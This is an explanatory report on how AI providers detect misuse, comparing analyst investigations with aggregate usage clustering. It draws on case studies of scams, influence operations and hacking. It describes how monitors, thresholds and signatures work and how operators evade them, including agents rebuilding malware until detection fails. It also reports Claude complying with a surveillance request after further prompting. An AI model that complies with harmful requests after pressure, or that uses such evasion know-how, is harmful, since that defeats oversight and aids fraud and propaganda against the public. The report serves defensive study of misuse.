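# Spotting new kinds of AI misuse: analyst investigations compared with aggregate usage analysis

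## What analysts and usage statistics can each see

Most people who use large language models, such as those behind OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, want help with work, study or daily life, but a few want help with fraud, propaganda or breaking into computers. The companies train their models to refuse harmful requests. Because much misuse consists of requests that do not appear harmful, they also search the records of how people have used their models.

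Analyst investigations and aggregate usage analysis are the two main ways to look for new kinds of AI misuse. In an analyst investigation, also called threat intelligence, people examine particular accounts, their conversations and outside evidence to establish who is doing what. In aggregate usage analysis, software summarises and groups a very large number of conversations, and staff see the groups instead of the individual chats. The best-documented system for aggregate analysis is Anthropic's Clio, which Tamkin, McCain and colleagues described in *Clio* (2024). Anthropic has since renamed it Anthropic Insights.

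### What makes a pattern of misuse new

A misuse pattern is a recurring harmful or forbidden use of a model, whether one person repeats it or many people do it. An operation is a sustained effort by one person or group, often through several accounts. A pattern is emerging if the actor, technique, scale or type of harm is new.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a set of case studies from December 2025 to August 2026, has examples of all four. A lone political hacker with stolen access keys kept up a campaign against several victims that, a year earlier, would have required many skilled people. A suspected Russian espionage group had AI agents test its malware against security products and rebuild it until the products no longer detected it. Criminals broke into one software company and then extracted data belonging to roughly 200 of its customers. Anthropic also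 now lists distillation, which means copying a model's abilities by training another model on its answers, as a separate harm area.

Much misuse is new in only one of these respects, and sometimes barely in that. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) repeatedly describes groups adding AI to their existing ways of working, and it reports no new tactics in the hacking cases. By 2026 Anthropic was describing AI agents that carried out much of an intrusion themselves, so this has changed at least for hacking. Romance scams are older than the internet, but OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) covers one with a new element, a chatbot that did the early flirting before human scammers took over. A search that looks only for unfamiliar content would probably miss a fraud like that, because only the speed has changed.

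### What a provider holds and what it lacks

An older version of Anthropic's *Privacy Policy* gives a fair idea of the data a provider has to work with. The provider holds what users type and upload, the model's answers, and each account's name, email address and phone number, plus payment details if the user pays. It also automatically receives the user's IP address and the rough location associated with it, the type of device and browser, the time zone, and the dates and times of use.

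Models that act on a user's behalf also make tool calls, which are instructions to other software to do things like read a file or send a message. ThePrint reported in June 2026 that Anthropic's new policy counts data from connected services among a user's inputs and the model's actions among its outputs. Once an outside service receives an instruction, it handles the data under its own rules.

Some businesses have a zero data retention contract, under which the provider does not keep their conversations, so neither method can examine them. Providers can change these terms. The law firm Mishcon de Reya, in *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model*, noted that Anthropic now requires 30 days' retention for queries to its Fable model so that it can detect misuse.

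The larger gap is in what happens outside the platform. OpenAI's *Influence and cyber operations* (2024) places AI companies in the middle of an operation. By the time the operators open a chatbot, they usually have their email addresses and social media accounts but have not yet published the posts or released the malware. The provider therefore sees drafts, but not the published posts, the people who read them or the money victims send. In the romance scam, OpenAI inferred from the scammers' messages that they might be handling hundreds of targets at a time and taking in thousands of dollars a day, but had no way to check either figure.

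A provider also can't see what the same people do with a rival's model or with one on their own computers. Schneier (2025), in *Report on the Malicious Uses of AI*, predicted that attackers would run their models locally within a year and that this kind of visibility would end. His timing was too pessimistic, since Anthropic was still catching state-linked groups on its own service in August 2026, but he seems right about the shift toward local models. One ChatGPT user whom OpenAI linked to Chinese law enforcement described influence work that relied partly on locally run models. OpenAI learned of it because the user asked ChatGPT to edit status reports on the work.

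### Twenty accounts and a blender

In a hypothetical case, twenty accounts each ask a chatbot for ten short, positive reviews of the same kitchen blender over one week. All twenty belong to one marketing firm, which posts the reviews on a shopping site under made-up customer names.

The provider's everyday defence is the safety classifier, an automated model that scores a single request or conversation for policy violations. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes a set of classifiers that run at once, each built to detect a specific type of harm. All 200 of the firm's requests would very likely pass, because someone who had bought the blender and liked it might ask for the same thing. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, by Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, gives a similar example: a user who tells Claude to click a button on a website could be testing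 the site or running a click farm that cheats advertisers. A score for that one click cannot show which. Coordinated abuse is misuse spread over many accounts, and it is often visible only when someone looks at the accounts together.

An analyst would need a lead, the first sign that starts an investigation. Suppose the shopping site complains to the provider about thirty glowing reviews that appeared in one weekend. The analyst searches for their wording, finds it in one account, and then finds nineteen more accounts that share its payment card or network address. In one of the conversations, the user has pasted in the client's brief and a list of invented customers, which shows that the reviews were fakes written for a client.

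The card, the network address and the sign-up emails are indicators, which are traces of an operation that others can search for. The provider bans the accounts and can pass suitable indicators to the shopping site, which may find more fake reviews that were written without this chatbot. In a real hacking case, OpenAI found that the email address behind one ChatGPT account had also, according to outside reporting, been used to send phishing messages (emails that trick people into giving up passwords or opening malware).

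Investigators may then attribute an operation, which means judging who is behind it and stating how confident they are. OpenAI's investigators wrote that the romance scam "very likely" came from Cambodia. They declined to make their own attribution for a group of Korean-language accounts, although the accounts' habits matched what security researchers know of North Korean hackers. Investigators used to treat an operation's technical skill as a clue to its sponsor, but Anthropic now considers that clue unreliable because AI gives individuals abilities that once required a well-funded team.

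Clio would examine the same accounts without starting from a complaint. It first extracts facets from each conversation, which are attributes such as the topic, the language or the number of turns. It turns the topic into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text, so that texts with similar meanings have similar embeddings. It then groups conversations with similar embeddings into clusters, and a model gives each cluster a title. Staff might see "Write positive reviews of kitchen appliances", with a count beside it.

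They might also see nothing. In ordinary use, no one may see a Clio cluster unless it meets an aggregation threshold, a minimum number of conversations and accounts. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), an outside study of how private information might leak from Clio, gives fifty chats as an example of such a minimum. If a run samples one conversation in ten, it will include about twenty of the firm's 200, too few to meet that minimum on their own. If they are grouped with conversations from thousands of honest shoppers, the cluster will meet the threshold, but its title will look innocent.

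Tamkin and colleagues reported that Anthropic drops the thresholds when it runs the analysis for safety work, and lets a small number of authorised staff trace results back to accounts. A reviewer could then notice that a tight cluster of conversations about one blender came from twenty accounts, and read those conversations. This is roughly how Anthropic found a real network of automated accounts in September 2024. The accounts were producing search-engine spam, but no single conversation broke Anthropic's rules.

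Recall is the share of real misuse that a detection method finds, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless activity that it wrongly flags. Suppose 10,000 honest people also asked for help with a review that week, and a detector flags 100 of them along with fifteen of the firm's twenty accounts. Its recall is 75% and its false positive rate is only 1%, yet about seven in eight of the accounts it flags belong to honest people, so someone still has to check them.

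### Depth against breadth

An analyst can judge a user's intent by reading the context around a request. OpenAI wrote that a meaningful share of threat activity falls into a "gray zone" of tasks such as translating, fixing code or building websites, where whether a request is abuse depends on its context. Sometimes the context makes the intent plain, as when some users in the romance scam asked ChatGPT for tax advice and gave their occupation as "scammer". More often the analyst has to infer the purpose from the pattern of behaviour, and may get it wrong.

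Analyst investigations have limited coverage. OpenAI disrupted and reported a little over 40 networks between February 2024 and October 2025, while a single analysis by Tamkin and colleagues covered a million conversations. Aggregate analysis can cover a wide population without suspecting anyone in it, so it may find misuse that nobody thought to look for. But it covers only conversations, and its designers concede that it cannot establish what a user meant to do and is no use for rare events, such as a single extreme misuse by one person.

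Aggregate usage analysis can begin without suspecting anyone, but it still depends on people's choices. Before the 2024 US elections, Anthropic's staff had Claude pick out conversations about American politics and voting, and clustered only those. Someone also has to write the question that the model answers about each conversation. Anthropic (2026), describing a pilot with outside researchers, warned that a badly worded question can put conversations in misleading categories, and that such errors are hard to catch when nobody can read the underlying text.

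Some tools sit between the two methods. Sumers and colleagues built one that summarises each interaction and then usually summarises all of a user's interactions together, so a reviewer gets a report on the account.

### How the two practices began

AI companies published threat reports before they published aggregate usage analyses. On 14 February 2024, OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI by state-affiliated threat actors* (2024) reported that the company, working with Microsoft, had closed the accounts of five groups linked to China, Iran, North Korea and Russia. OpenAI's *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (2024) followed on 30 May and covered attempts to sway public opinion while hiding who was behind them. Anthropic announced Clio on 12 December 2024 in *Clio* (2024), and published threat reports in March, August and November 2025 and in September 2026.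 In spring 2026 it let three outside research groups use Clio, by then renamed, to study roughly 250,000 conversations each.

### Questions to put to a published finding

How a search starts affects what it finds. OpenAI found the accounts of SweetSpecter, a suspected Chinese hacking group, after a tip that the group was sending malicious emails to OpenAI's own staff. It found an Iranian influence operation on ChatGPT after Microsoft had exposed the operation's websites. These were good leads, but a provider that depends on tips will mostly find the kinds of operation its informants already watch. Aggregate analysis is similarly limited by which conversations are sampled and what question is asked about them, so an analysis of election conversations cannot find romance scams, however common they are.

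Clio's published results cover the free and Pro versions of Claude.ai but not business customers, so they would not include fraud run through company accounts. Threat reports have different blind spots, mainly the other platforms and models that an operation uses.

How far a finding generalises also depends on which cases it covers. Anthropic wrote of its September 2026 cases that they "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel it had found, so counting them reveals little about what is common. Larger samples need the same care. Anthropic also analysed 832 accounts that it had found through both automated safeguards and investigations, and had banned for cyber abuse between March 2025 and March 2026. According to GovTech Review's *Anthropic study reports on AI use in cyber attacks* (2026), these were only the banned accounts with enough detail for a thorough assessment. A percentage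 of the 832 therefore covers only abusers whom Anthropic caught and could describe well, and a count of bans cannot show how many it never caught.

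## Investigating a suspected operation, from the first lead to the ban

*Threat Intelligence*, Anthropic's web page about the team that investigates misuse of Claude, divides the work into six steps: detect, investigate, attribute, disrupt, strengthen and share. In practice the steps overlap. Investigators may ban one group of accounts while still looking for others, and one case can provide the lead for the next.

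In a video whose transcript is on Hugging Face, Jacob Klein, who leads the team, described its job as "finding and deeply understanding sophisticated cases of misuse". That is narrower than finding misuse in general, and it probably explains a good deal about which cases Anthropic publishes.

### Detecting: where leads come from

Anthropic gets its leads from its detection tools, its enforcement team, intelligence partners and public sources. An analyst then decides which leads are worth investigating. The text of a single request often doesn't help much with that decision, as with the blender reviews.

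An operation's scale can reveal it even when its content does not. In a recorded event (OpenAI, 2026), OpenAI investigator Ben Nimmo described a 2024 case in which someone used the company's API, the interface through which programs send requests to a model. The user had the model reply to the same tweet repeatedly, with a different personality each time, apparently on behalf of hundreds of social media accounts. Nimmo said that such an operation is easier to detect because it is big, and that one ban stops all of it.

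In its September 2026 report, Anthropic briefly explained how it found each of nine influence operations. The table uses Anthropic's codes for the actors (GTG stands for Generative Threat Group). The last column gives Anthropic's rating of each operation's reach on the six-category Breakout Scale, where One is the lowest.

| Operation | How Anthropic says it found it | Reach |
|---|---|---|
| Russian-run radio content in the Central African Republic (GTG-04001) | Tip from INPACT/All Eyes on Wagner | Four |
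| Pro-government tweets in Kenya (GTG-54004) | Tip from OpenAI | One |
| Election-manipulation platform aimed at Malaysia (GTG-84005) | "Internal detections" | Two |
| Russian state-media newsrooms (GTG-24015) | "Internal detections" | None given |
| French advertising agency's fake news sites (GTG-54002) | "Ongoing investigations" into influence operations "in the region" | Two |
| Three Iranian propaganda bodies (GTG-34001) | "Internal investigations" | Three |
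| Fake news favouring Bangladesh's Awami League (GTG-54006) | "Internal investigations" | Three |
| Iranian opposition movement in exile (GTG-84006) | "Internal investigations" | Two |
| Campaign against the Muslim Brotherhood, directed from the United Arab Emirates (GTG-84002) | "Internal investigations" | Three |

Going by their labels, only two of the nine began with an outside tip. There may have been more, because the label "internal investigations" doesn't specify what prompted the work. In the Kenyan case, OpenAI sent a tip and Anthropic then "conducted an internal investigation". Any of the other four internal investigations could have begun the same way, or with a newspaper article, a classifier alert or an account left over from an earlier case.

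"Internal detections" is a little more informative. Anthropic wrote that planning a campaign, choosing targets and writing the material all produce signals that its systems are trained to detect, so the phrase probably refers to an automated alert. The alert could have come from a classifier that scored one conversation, a summary of everything an account did, or a cluster. None of the nine explanations mentions clustering, which may have contributed to all seven of the cases without a tip or to none of them. These cases therefore can't help decide how to split a budget between analysts and aggregate analysis. Companies could help by publishing the first signal in each case, the date it arrived and the date of the ban.

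The Central African case shows how outsiders can contribute evidence, such as financial figures, that an AI company is unlikely to find in its chat records. All Eyes on Wagner's *Manufacturing enemies* (2026) draws on 1,400 leaked pages belonging to Politology, formerly the influence branch of the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary company. Russia's foreign intelligence service now controls Politology. According to the leaked budgets, Politology set aside about $1.5 million for influence work in the country between January and October 2024. It apparently paid $22,750 for 39 articles about one detained aid consultant.

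Anthropic could see how the operation produced its content. A Russian speaker in Bangui, the capital, was using Claude to turn talking points into daily scripts and posts for Radio Lengo Songo, a station that the Wagner Group had created in 2017. The same user had Claude write staff contracts requiring loyalty to "Russia and its contingent", design a system for scoring the station's journalists, and recommend whom to dismiss. When Claude flagged the political weighting in the scores, the user gave the weighting a neutral name and kept it. But Claude refused to name real people as militants, a request intended to get the security forces to act against them.

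Anthropic wrote that All Eyes on Wagner's reporting helped start its review and also "independently confirmed" who was involved. Confirmation from the group that sent the tip is weaker evidence than confirmation from a third party, because a mistaken identification would appear in both the tip and the confirmation. The user's own sessions are separate evidence, which reduces the risk of a mistake here.

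### Investigating: from one account to a network

An investigator who opens a suspicious account has to decide how much of it to read, which other accounts are connected to it, and whether the activity is deceptive. Reading everything is often impractical, and Anthropic based its description of the Central African account's politics on "sampled activity". Zhang said OpenAI's team judges behaviour, mainly whether people are trying to manipulate opinion while hiding who they are.

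Anthropic described the French case in unusual detail, so we use it to illustrate the remaining steps. The case began with one Claude account that produced political articles in a rigid format. In each prompt, the user required the same machine-readable structure, exact character limits and three or four internal links per article. Some articles were new, and others were rewrites of work by real journalists. The user had Claude rewrite the same story with opposite political slants for different audiences, add a political angle to stories that had none, and move stories to unrelated countries without their original context.

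Anthropic's investigators then looked for the articles outside Claude. They found about 70 websites that resembled independent local newsrooms and published in about 20 languages under the names of made-up reporters. Each site had a matching account on X, and more than 250 other X accounts commented on and spread the articles. Many of those accounts had AI-generated profile photos. On 11 September 2025, the sites published almost identical articles about the conflict between the Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC) and Rwanda within three minutes of each other, adjusting the tone for each region.

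The hosting is better evidence than the three minutes, because honest local papers also publish the same news agency story within minutes of each other. All of the roughly 70 sites ran on shared infrastructure behind a single deployment, which Anthropic could tie to one operator account. Their owners had registered the domains from France within ten weeks in mid-2025. Papers that use the same news agency don't normally have all of that in common, and their reporters are real people, unlike the ones on these sites.

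Investigators needed evidence from both the Claude account and the websites. Many legitimate publishers ask a model to rewrite stories in a fixed format, so the account alone could have looked like one of theirs. Someone with only the websites could have shown that they were connected, but would not have known that one customer was requesting the same story with opposite slants.

This kind of work is slow, and the people who do it are expensive. Anthropic's job advertisement for a *Technical Scaled Abuse Threat Investigator* offers $230,000 to $290,000 plus equity for investigating fraud, scams, distillation and other large-scale abuse. In June 2025 OpenAI was already calling AI a "force multiplier" for its investigators. A year later, the investigators were using Codex, the company's coding agent, and other AI agents to identify suspicious patterns and support open-source research, OpenAI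 said at the event with Nimmo and Zhang. Nimmo said they use a lot of AI to help pick out a small minority of hostile users from a mass of innocent activity. An agent told to look for links between accounts may report meaningless ones, so a person still needs to check the important links against the original records.

### Attributing: how sure, and of what

Attribution involves judging which accounts belong together, who runs them, and who is paying. Investigators may be able to answer the earlier questions but not the later ones. In the French case, Anthropic attributed the network to LKM Company, a digital advertising agency in France, without qualification, but was more cautious about the clients. It saw signs that one or more of them had a stake in the conflict between the DRC and Rwanda, but could not confirm who they were and found no evidence that any government directed the work.

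Anthropic described a "heavy focus" on the DRC and counted 318 articles about it. That is less than 4% of the at least 8,913 articles the network published, or about as many as two or three of its 70 sites would publish on average. Other evidence does support a focus on the DRC. The network's DRC page was for a time its most shared, and most of the fake personas following its X accounts in the first weeks had ties to the country. But Anthropic found the account while investigating influence operations "in the region", which presumably means central Africa, and people studying central Africa will notice central African articles first.

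Anthropic rates its confidence in particular claims as low, medium or high. In one Chinese surveillance case, it had high confidence that two groups of accounts belonged to the same actor, but only medium confidence that the actor was a contractor with government clients. Describing the whole case as high-confidence would overstate what Anthropic concluded. In another such case, it had low confidence that the actor was a contractor for state security rather than a state security body itself.

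OpenAI tends to write "likely" or "very likely" and to list its clues. In February 2026 it judged that a group of accounts posing as a Hong Kong consultancy "likely originated in China". The users were mostly active during mainland business hours and wrote in simplified Chinese characters, whereas people in Hong Kong typically use traditional ones. Zhang mentioned similar clues for a network that posed as Americans complaining about data centres: prompts in Chinese and activity during Beijing office hours.

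Even together, these clues don't distinguish Beijing from Singapore, which also uses simplified characters and is in the same time zone. In the data centre case, Zhang's team also had signs of a link to a Chinese technology company and draft reports suggesting that the company worked for provincial governments. That evidence probably supported the conclusion more strongly.

Sometimes users say who they are, and investigators have to decide whether to believe them. In an operation OpenAI named "Sneer Review", a user claimed to work for the Chinese Propaganda Department. OpenAI reported the claim but had no independent evidence for it. The accounts had also drafted a performance review describing how staff ran the operation, and the steps in it closely matched the posting OpenAI could see on social media. This match is good evidence that the users ran the operation, but it doesn't establish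 who employed them.

### Disrupting: ban now or keep watching

An immediate ban stops the provider's model from contributing to the harm, but the investigator can no longer see what the user is doing. The ban also alerts the user, who can move elsewhere. Waiting may reveal the rest of a network. The person behind the Bangladeshi fake news rotated through 29 Claude accounts, so banning only the first would have achieved very little.

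The choice between watching an operation and banning it should depend mostly on how quickly the harm grows. In one hacking case, criminals went from a single stolen token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours, so watching for a week would be hard to justify. Watching a set of fake news sites with almost no readers is much less risky. Investigators can also ban the accounts they know about and use the traces those accounts left to find others. Anthropic did this with several groups of Chinese accounts, and it was still mapping the wider networks when it published its report.

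Anthropic's statement that it disrupted the French network "early, before it could build an authentic audience" fits poorly with the dates. The operators created most of the commenting accounts in June and July 2025, and the near-identical articles appeared on 11 September. Anthropic gave no date for the ban, but its report covers activity it disrupted from December 2025 onward, so the ban came at least four months after the operators created most of those accounts and at least eleven weeks after the articles appeared.

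Anthropic also wrote that it "detected signs" of coordination on 11 September. If its staff noticed the articles that day, they took at least eleven weeks to act, perhaps because they were mapping the network. If 11 September is only the date of the articles, Anthropic may have detected the network much later, and outsiders cannot tell how quickly it responded. Either way, the network published about 127 articles per site, so it had already produced a lot by the time Anthropic disrupted it.

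The claim about the audience is better supported, since Anthropic found little engagement with most of the content. But it also observed that influence operations often fail to reach real people, so a small audience is not much evidence that the ban prevented a larger one. The operators had designed the articles to raise the sites' search rankings. Readers who arrive through a search may leave no likes or comments, so they could be missing from public engagement figures.

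What an operation does after a ban is a better test. When OpenAI banned the operation that had used one API account for hundreds of personas, the operation's social media accounts went silent for about ten weeks. Nimmo said at an OpenAI event in October 2025 that the accounts then resumed posting without OpenAI's models, and that a few months later Anthropic reported catching the same operation on Claude. Ten weeks is a modest success, but OpenAI at least measured it, while Anthropic gave no comparable figure for the French sites.

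### Rating an operation's reach

A provider can ban an account without knowing whether anyone read what it produced. Both companies describe how widely content spread using the Breakout Scale from the Brookings Institution, an American think tank. Category One covers content that stays within one community on one platform, and higher categories mean wider exposure. OpenAI has used Category Two for activity on several platforms with little evidence that real people picked it up, and Category Three for activity that also drew engagement on several platforms.

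Anthropic gave the Central African operation a Four because a radio station broadcast its content every day and local news outlets carried it. The campaign from the United Arab Emirates got a Three because Anthropic could not confirm broad public attention or an effect on policy.

The two companies seem to apply the categories slightly differently. Anthropic rated the Bangladeshi operation Three because matching videos appeared on channels across several platforms, although it found no evidence that they reached a wider audience. That sounds more like a Two by OpenAI's description. So a one-category difference between different companies' reports may not mean much.

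Fake engagement also makes an operation harder to rate. Sneer Review posted a TikTok video attacking a Pakistani activist. The video displayed 199 comments, and the network had generated 220, according to OpenAI's records. If most of the comments were fake, the likes and views might be too. OpenAI rated the operation at the low end of Three, assuming the engagement figures were authentic, and wrote that it would lower the rating if more evidence suggested otherwise. Other raters could usefully state their assumptions and what would change their rating in the same way.

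The scale also does not separate AI's contribution from the distributor's. Radio Lengo Songo was on air years before anyone could have used Claude to write its scripts. OpenAI found that some AI-generated posts received tens of thousands of views while others from the same batch received almost none, and thought the likely reason was the popularity of the accounts that posted them.

### Strengthening defences and sharing what was found

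After a ban, investigators pass their findings to colleagues who can improve the defences. At Anthropic, investigators work in the same Safeguards team as specialists in policy, enforcement, product, data science and engineering. The findings often lead to an automated detector for the operation's habits, which Anthropic calls its behavioural signature. Staff can also search all traffic for these habits to find similar cases.

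The Kenyan case shows why a good signature is difficult to write. One user had Claude write batches of exactly 50 tweets and told it to make them look like spontaneous comments from ordinary people. Many of the tweets praised the energy minister for stopping a rise in electricity prices, and others claimed that the opposition coalition was breaking apart before the 2027 election. The batch size is easy to search for, but the user applied the same template to advertising for shops, and an honest marketing agency might also order 50 tweets. A detector that looks for exactly 50 will miss a batch of 49, and a looser one will flag many advertisers.

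Signatures can also go out of date. Nimmo recalled that around 2018 and 2019, operators began giving fake accounts computer-generated faces, which investigators could not trace to an original photo. After about a week of looking at them, his team realised that the eyes were always in the same position. A colleague built a tool that found such pictures in bulk, and the faces became a reliable way to catch fake accounts. But Nimmo said that operators try to avoid giveaways that have become widely known, so a published signature may soon stop working.

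Investigations can also reveal where the model's safeguards failed. In one Chinese surveillance case, Claude refused a request and then complied after further prompting. In another, it helped across many sessions without any intervention. Anthropic is using both findings in its model training and new safeguards.

Sharing information matters because a banned user can go to another company. Anthropic found the Kenyan account after OpenAI told it about repeat offenders on its own platform. But the operation that fell silent for ten weeks moved from OpenAI's models to Anthropic's months before Anthropic exposed it. Nimmo said OpenAI could not see where it went after that.

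Companies also publish indicators. Martin (2026), in *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations*, noted that Anthropic's report, unlike similar reporting from OpenAI, contains indicators that security teams can use, but that it gives no broader figures on the scale of misuse. For the French network, Anthropic published a sample of the domains and the identifier of the shared deployment, and made the full list of domains available separately. Anyone can search for a published indicator or use it to check the company's work. But operators can also learn from it which traces to change, which is a reason to share some indicators privately.

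### Where investigators go wrong

Investigators are good at recognising actors they already know, which can distort what they find. In October 2025 Nimmo said that many of the operations OpenAI had disrupted were already known to researchers and had simply added ChatGPT to their work, though in June 2026 he said he was proud that quite a few had not been reported before.

Staffing probably also affects which cases a company finds. Zhang specialises in misuse by Chinese actors, and OpenAI judged that four of the ten cases in its June 2025 report likely came from China. That share may reflect how much abuse comes from China or how many people were looking for it. A company could get some evidence on this by assigning a few investigators to a neglected region or language for several months and seeing whether new cases appear.

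Another common error is to infer a sponsor from the content. In the Kenyan case, Anthropic thought the tone and hashtags made it plausible that the campaign was aligned with the ruling coalition, and it considered the mix of messages consistent with a single electoral effort. A freelance marketer with several clients could have left the same traces, and this user was also advertising shops. Anthropic acknowledged that it had not identified the people or organisation responsible, but it also wrote that it had removed "the organization behind" the activity, presumably meaning the customer organisation registered with Anthropic.

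The French case has a similar weakness. Anthropic wrote that the network changed sides according to who was paying, but it could not confirm the identity of any customer. Customers may well exist, since the operator is an advertising agency. But an agency could also publish slanted stories on both sides because they attract search traffic that it can sell to advertisers. An investigator would need invoices, client messages or similar evidence to tell which explanation is right.

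Reliance on tips is easier to check. When a tip leads to a real operation, the provider can look back at whether its own systems had flagged the account and, if so, why nobody acted. Anthropic first identified the Central African network after a tip, even though the user had been producing propaganda daily and had also forged government documents. Recording each such case as a miss by its own detection would give the provider some direct evidence about its recall, though only for the kinds of operation that outsiders notice.

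## What investigators have caught in fraud, influence operations and cyber abuse

In most published cases of fraud and propaganda, people used the model for office work, such as translating messages, drafting posts and writing reports for their managers. In the hacking cases Anthropic has published since August 2025, the model often carried out much of the attack itself. This difference affects what investigators can see and partly explains why the companies disagree about how much AI has changed misuse.

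### Fraud

In February 2026, OpenAI described a romance scam it called "Date Bait". The scammers ran social media ads for a fake dating and escort service, aimed at Indonesian men interested in golf, yachts and fine dining. The ads led to a chatbot that posed as a receptionist, flirted with the men and sent them to the messaging app Telegram. There, staff using ChatGPT pressed them to pay for a series of increasingly expensive "tasks", ending with a payment the scammers called the "kill".

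OpenAI did not explain what led it to these accounts. Once investigators had opened them, the purpose must have been fairly obvious, because the scammers were also using ChatGPT to run the business. They had it produce daily reports that gave each target an estimated "kill" value. They also made requests that an honest company might make, asking it to analyse their finances, track the performance of a "Reception Team", and translate between Chinese-speaking supervisors and Indonesian-speaking workers.

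It is harder to tell how much money the scam made. OpenAI described it as "likely defrauding hundreds of victims a month", but its evidence was that the scammers may have been talking to hundreds of targets at a time, some of whom may not have lost any money. OpenAI also seems to have converted one sum wrongly. It reproduced a letter demanding 20.5 million rupiah from a victim and gave the value as $12,000, but at roughly 17,000 rupiah to the dollar, it would be about $1,200. These figures are too unreliable for estimating what AI-assisted fraud costs, though the mistake doesn't cast doubt on the scam itself.

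The same OpenAI report covers "False Witness", a scam aimed at people who had already lost money to fraud. The scammers, who were also very likely in Cambodia, invented at least six law firms that offered to recover the losses for upfront fees. They also impersonated real lawyers and the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center. They mostly used ChatGPT to translate messages and make their replies read like an American lawyer's, though some used it to make fake bar association cards.

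OpenAI's investigators found much of the evidence against the firms outside ChatGPT. They found no record of state bar licences for the firms, some of which gave street addresses that did not appear to exist. Very little about the scheme was new. The FBI had warned the public about it in August 2025, six months before OpenAI's report. That warning makes False Witness the better supported of the two cases, because OpenAI is not the only source for the scam's existence.

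In July, OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) described a larger case that began with a tip from WhatsApp. A network in or around the Cambodian city of Poipet ran romance, investment and gambling scams and impersonated police. The users worked in similar ways whatever the scam, inventing personas, forging documents and asking victims for proof of payment. A provider that assigns each type of scam to a different team could easily have counted this network several times or missed that it was one network.

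Some users in the network kept records of workers' debts, fines and salary deductions. Other conversations mentioned detention and escape attempts. OpenAI treated these as signs of human trafficking and shared what it found with the authorities, although it could not establish any individual's circumstances. A scammer whose messages an investigator reads may therefore have been forced to write them. A ban does not help that person, which is a good reason to decide in advance whom to contact when such signs appear.

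Fraud can also look like ordinary work when the person doing it is lying about who they are. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) described North Koreans who used Claude to get and keep remote jobs at foreign technology companies, with the pay intended for the regime's weapons programmes. Anthropic found the accounts through public reporting and information from partners. Building web interfaces made up 61% of their activity and other programming another 26%, so from the topics alone they would have looked like a fairly typical group of software developers.

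Anthropic thought this case showed a change in who can commit the fraud, because the workers appeared unable to do basic technical tasks or write professional messages without Claude. If so, North Korea no longer needs to train them for years. But skilled programmers also hand a lot of routine work to models, so it is hard to tell from chat records whether the workers lacked these skills or chose not to use them.

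### Influence operations

OpenAI learned the most about Chinese influence work from one ChatGPT account, linked to a person associated with Chinese law enforcement. In mid-October 2025, the user asked for help planning a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who has since become Japan's prime minister. Takaichi had criticised the state of human rights in Inner Mongolia. ChatGPT refused. At the end of the month, the user asked ChatGPT to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign.

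The status report contained a hashtag that the campaign claimed to have launched. OpenAI searched for it and found a small number of posts on X, Pixiv and Blogspot, many of them from accounts created in late October. The hashtag was unusual enough that coincidence is unlikely. None of the posts appeared to come from OpenAI's models, so the user had apparently run the campaign without them.

Hardly anyone saw the posts. By late November, no YouTube video from the campaign had more than four views, and the most popular meme on Pixiv had 108. The campaign may have reached somewhat more people, because the user reported that the platforms had removed almost 200 of its accounts within days.

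The user's other reports described a much larger programme of "cyber special operations" against critics of the Chinese Communist Party, with 300 operators in the user's province, equivalent teams in other provinces, and more than 100 tactics. According to one report, operators had posed as US immigration officials to intimidate a dissident. OpenAI matched some claims to public evidence. For example, the user described spreading a fake obituary of the dissident Jie Lijian, and journalists had reported such obituaries in 2023. OpenAI could not confirm the staffing or most of the offline intimidation.

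People reporting to their superiors have a reason to exaggerate, so the unflattering parts of these reports are probably the most reliable. In one update, the user recorded more than 50,000 posts on over 200 Western platforms. Fewer than 150 of the posts, or 0.3%, received more than 300 shares or comments.

The tactics were mostly familiar, and US prosecutors had accused Chinese officers of similar harassment in 2023. The new part was how much a provider could learn about an operation that mostly used other tools. Because the operation had those other tools, it probably lost little more than editing help when the account was banned.

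In June 2026, OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) added two Chinese campaigns. One was the network that posed as Americans complaining about data centres, and the other criticised US tariffs and had links to accounts on X that falsely claimed someone had stolen ChatGPT users' data. OpenAI is not a neutral observer of either subject, but it reported that most posts got little or no engagement and rated the activity Category One on the Breakout Scale. It also wrote that the data centre group's content appeared on several platforms, so Category Two might have been more consistent, though the difference matters little in practice.

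Some Russian operations have used invented institutions to appear credible. In August 2026, OpenAI banned accounts that had promoted a dubious think tank. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *OpenAI bans Russian ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content* that researchers the think tank listed as affiliates denied any connection to it. The Council on Foreign Relations confirmed in *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations* that the list included some of its own experts, who had never agreed to be on it. The operation's posts reached few people.

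Two operations did considerably better, according to OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (October 2026). *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) describes both. The operators of the Russian one, "Dark Clark", set up a research centre that claimed to study the Indian diaspora in Latin America. They hired local people, who wrote much of the centre's research and apparently didn't know they were working for Russians. The operators also used ChatGPT to make fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings. Some of the false claims reached enough people that fact-checkers examined them and officials issued denials. OpenAI saw signs of a link to Politology, the organisation whose leaked budgets covered influence work in the Central African Republic.

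The Iranian operation, "Bogus Bylines", used seven invented journalists to pitch articles about the conflict between the United States and Iran. OpenAI found nearly 100 articles from July 2025 to October 2026 under their names in about a dozen publications. One publication had almost 2 million Facebook followers. The operators also produced batches of social media comments, which drew very little response.

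According to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026), the Russian accounts mostly used ChatGPT to write reports to their superiors, much as the Chinese user had. In internal reports, the operations claimed that news outlets had picked up their stories and that one story had prompted a response from a member of the European Parliament. OpenAI investigated these claims and found that stories placed in established media seemed to have reached more people than posts from fake accounts.

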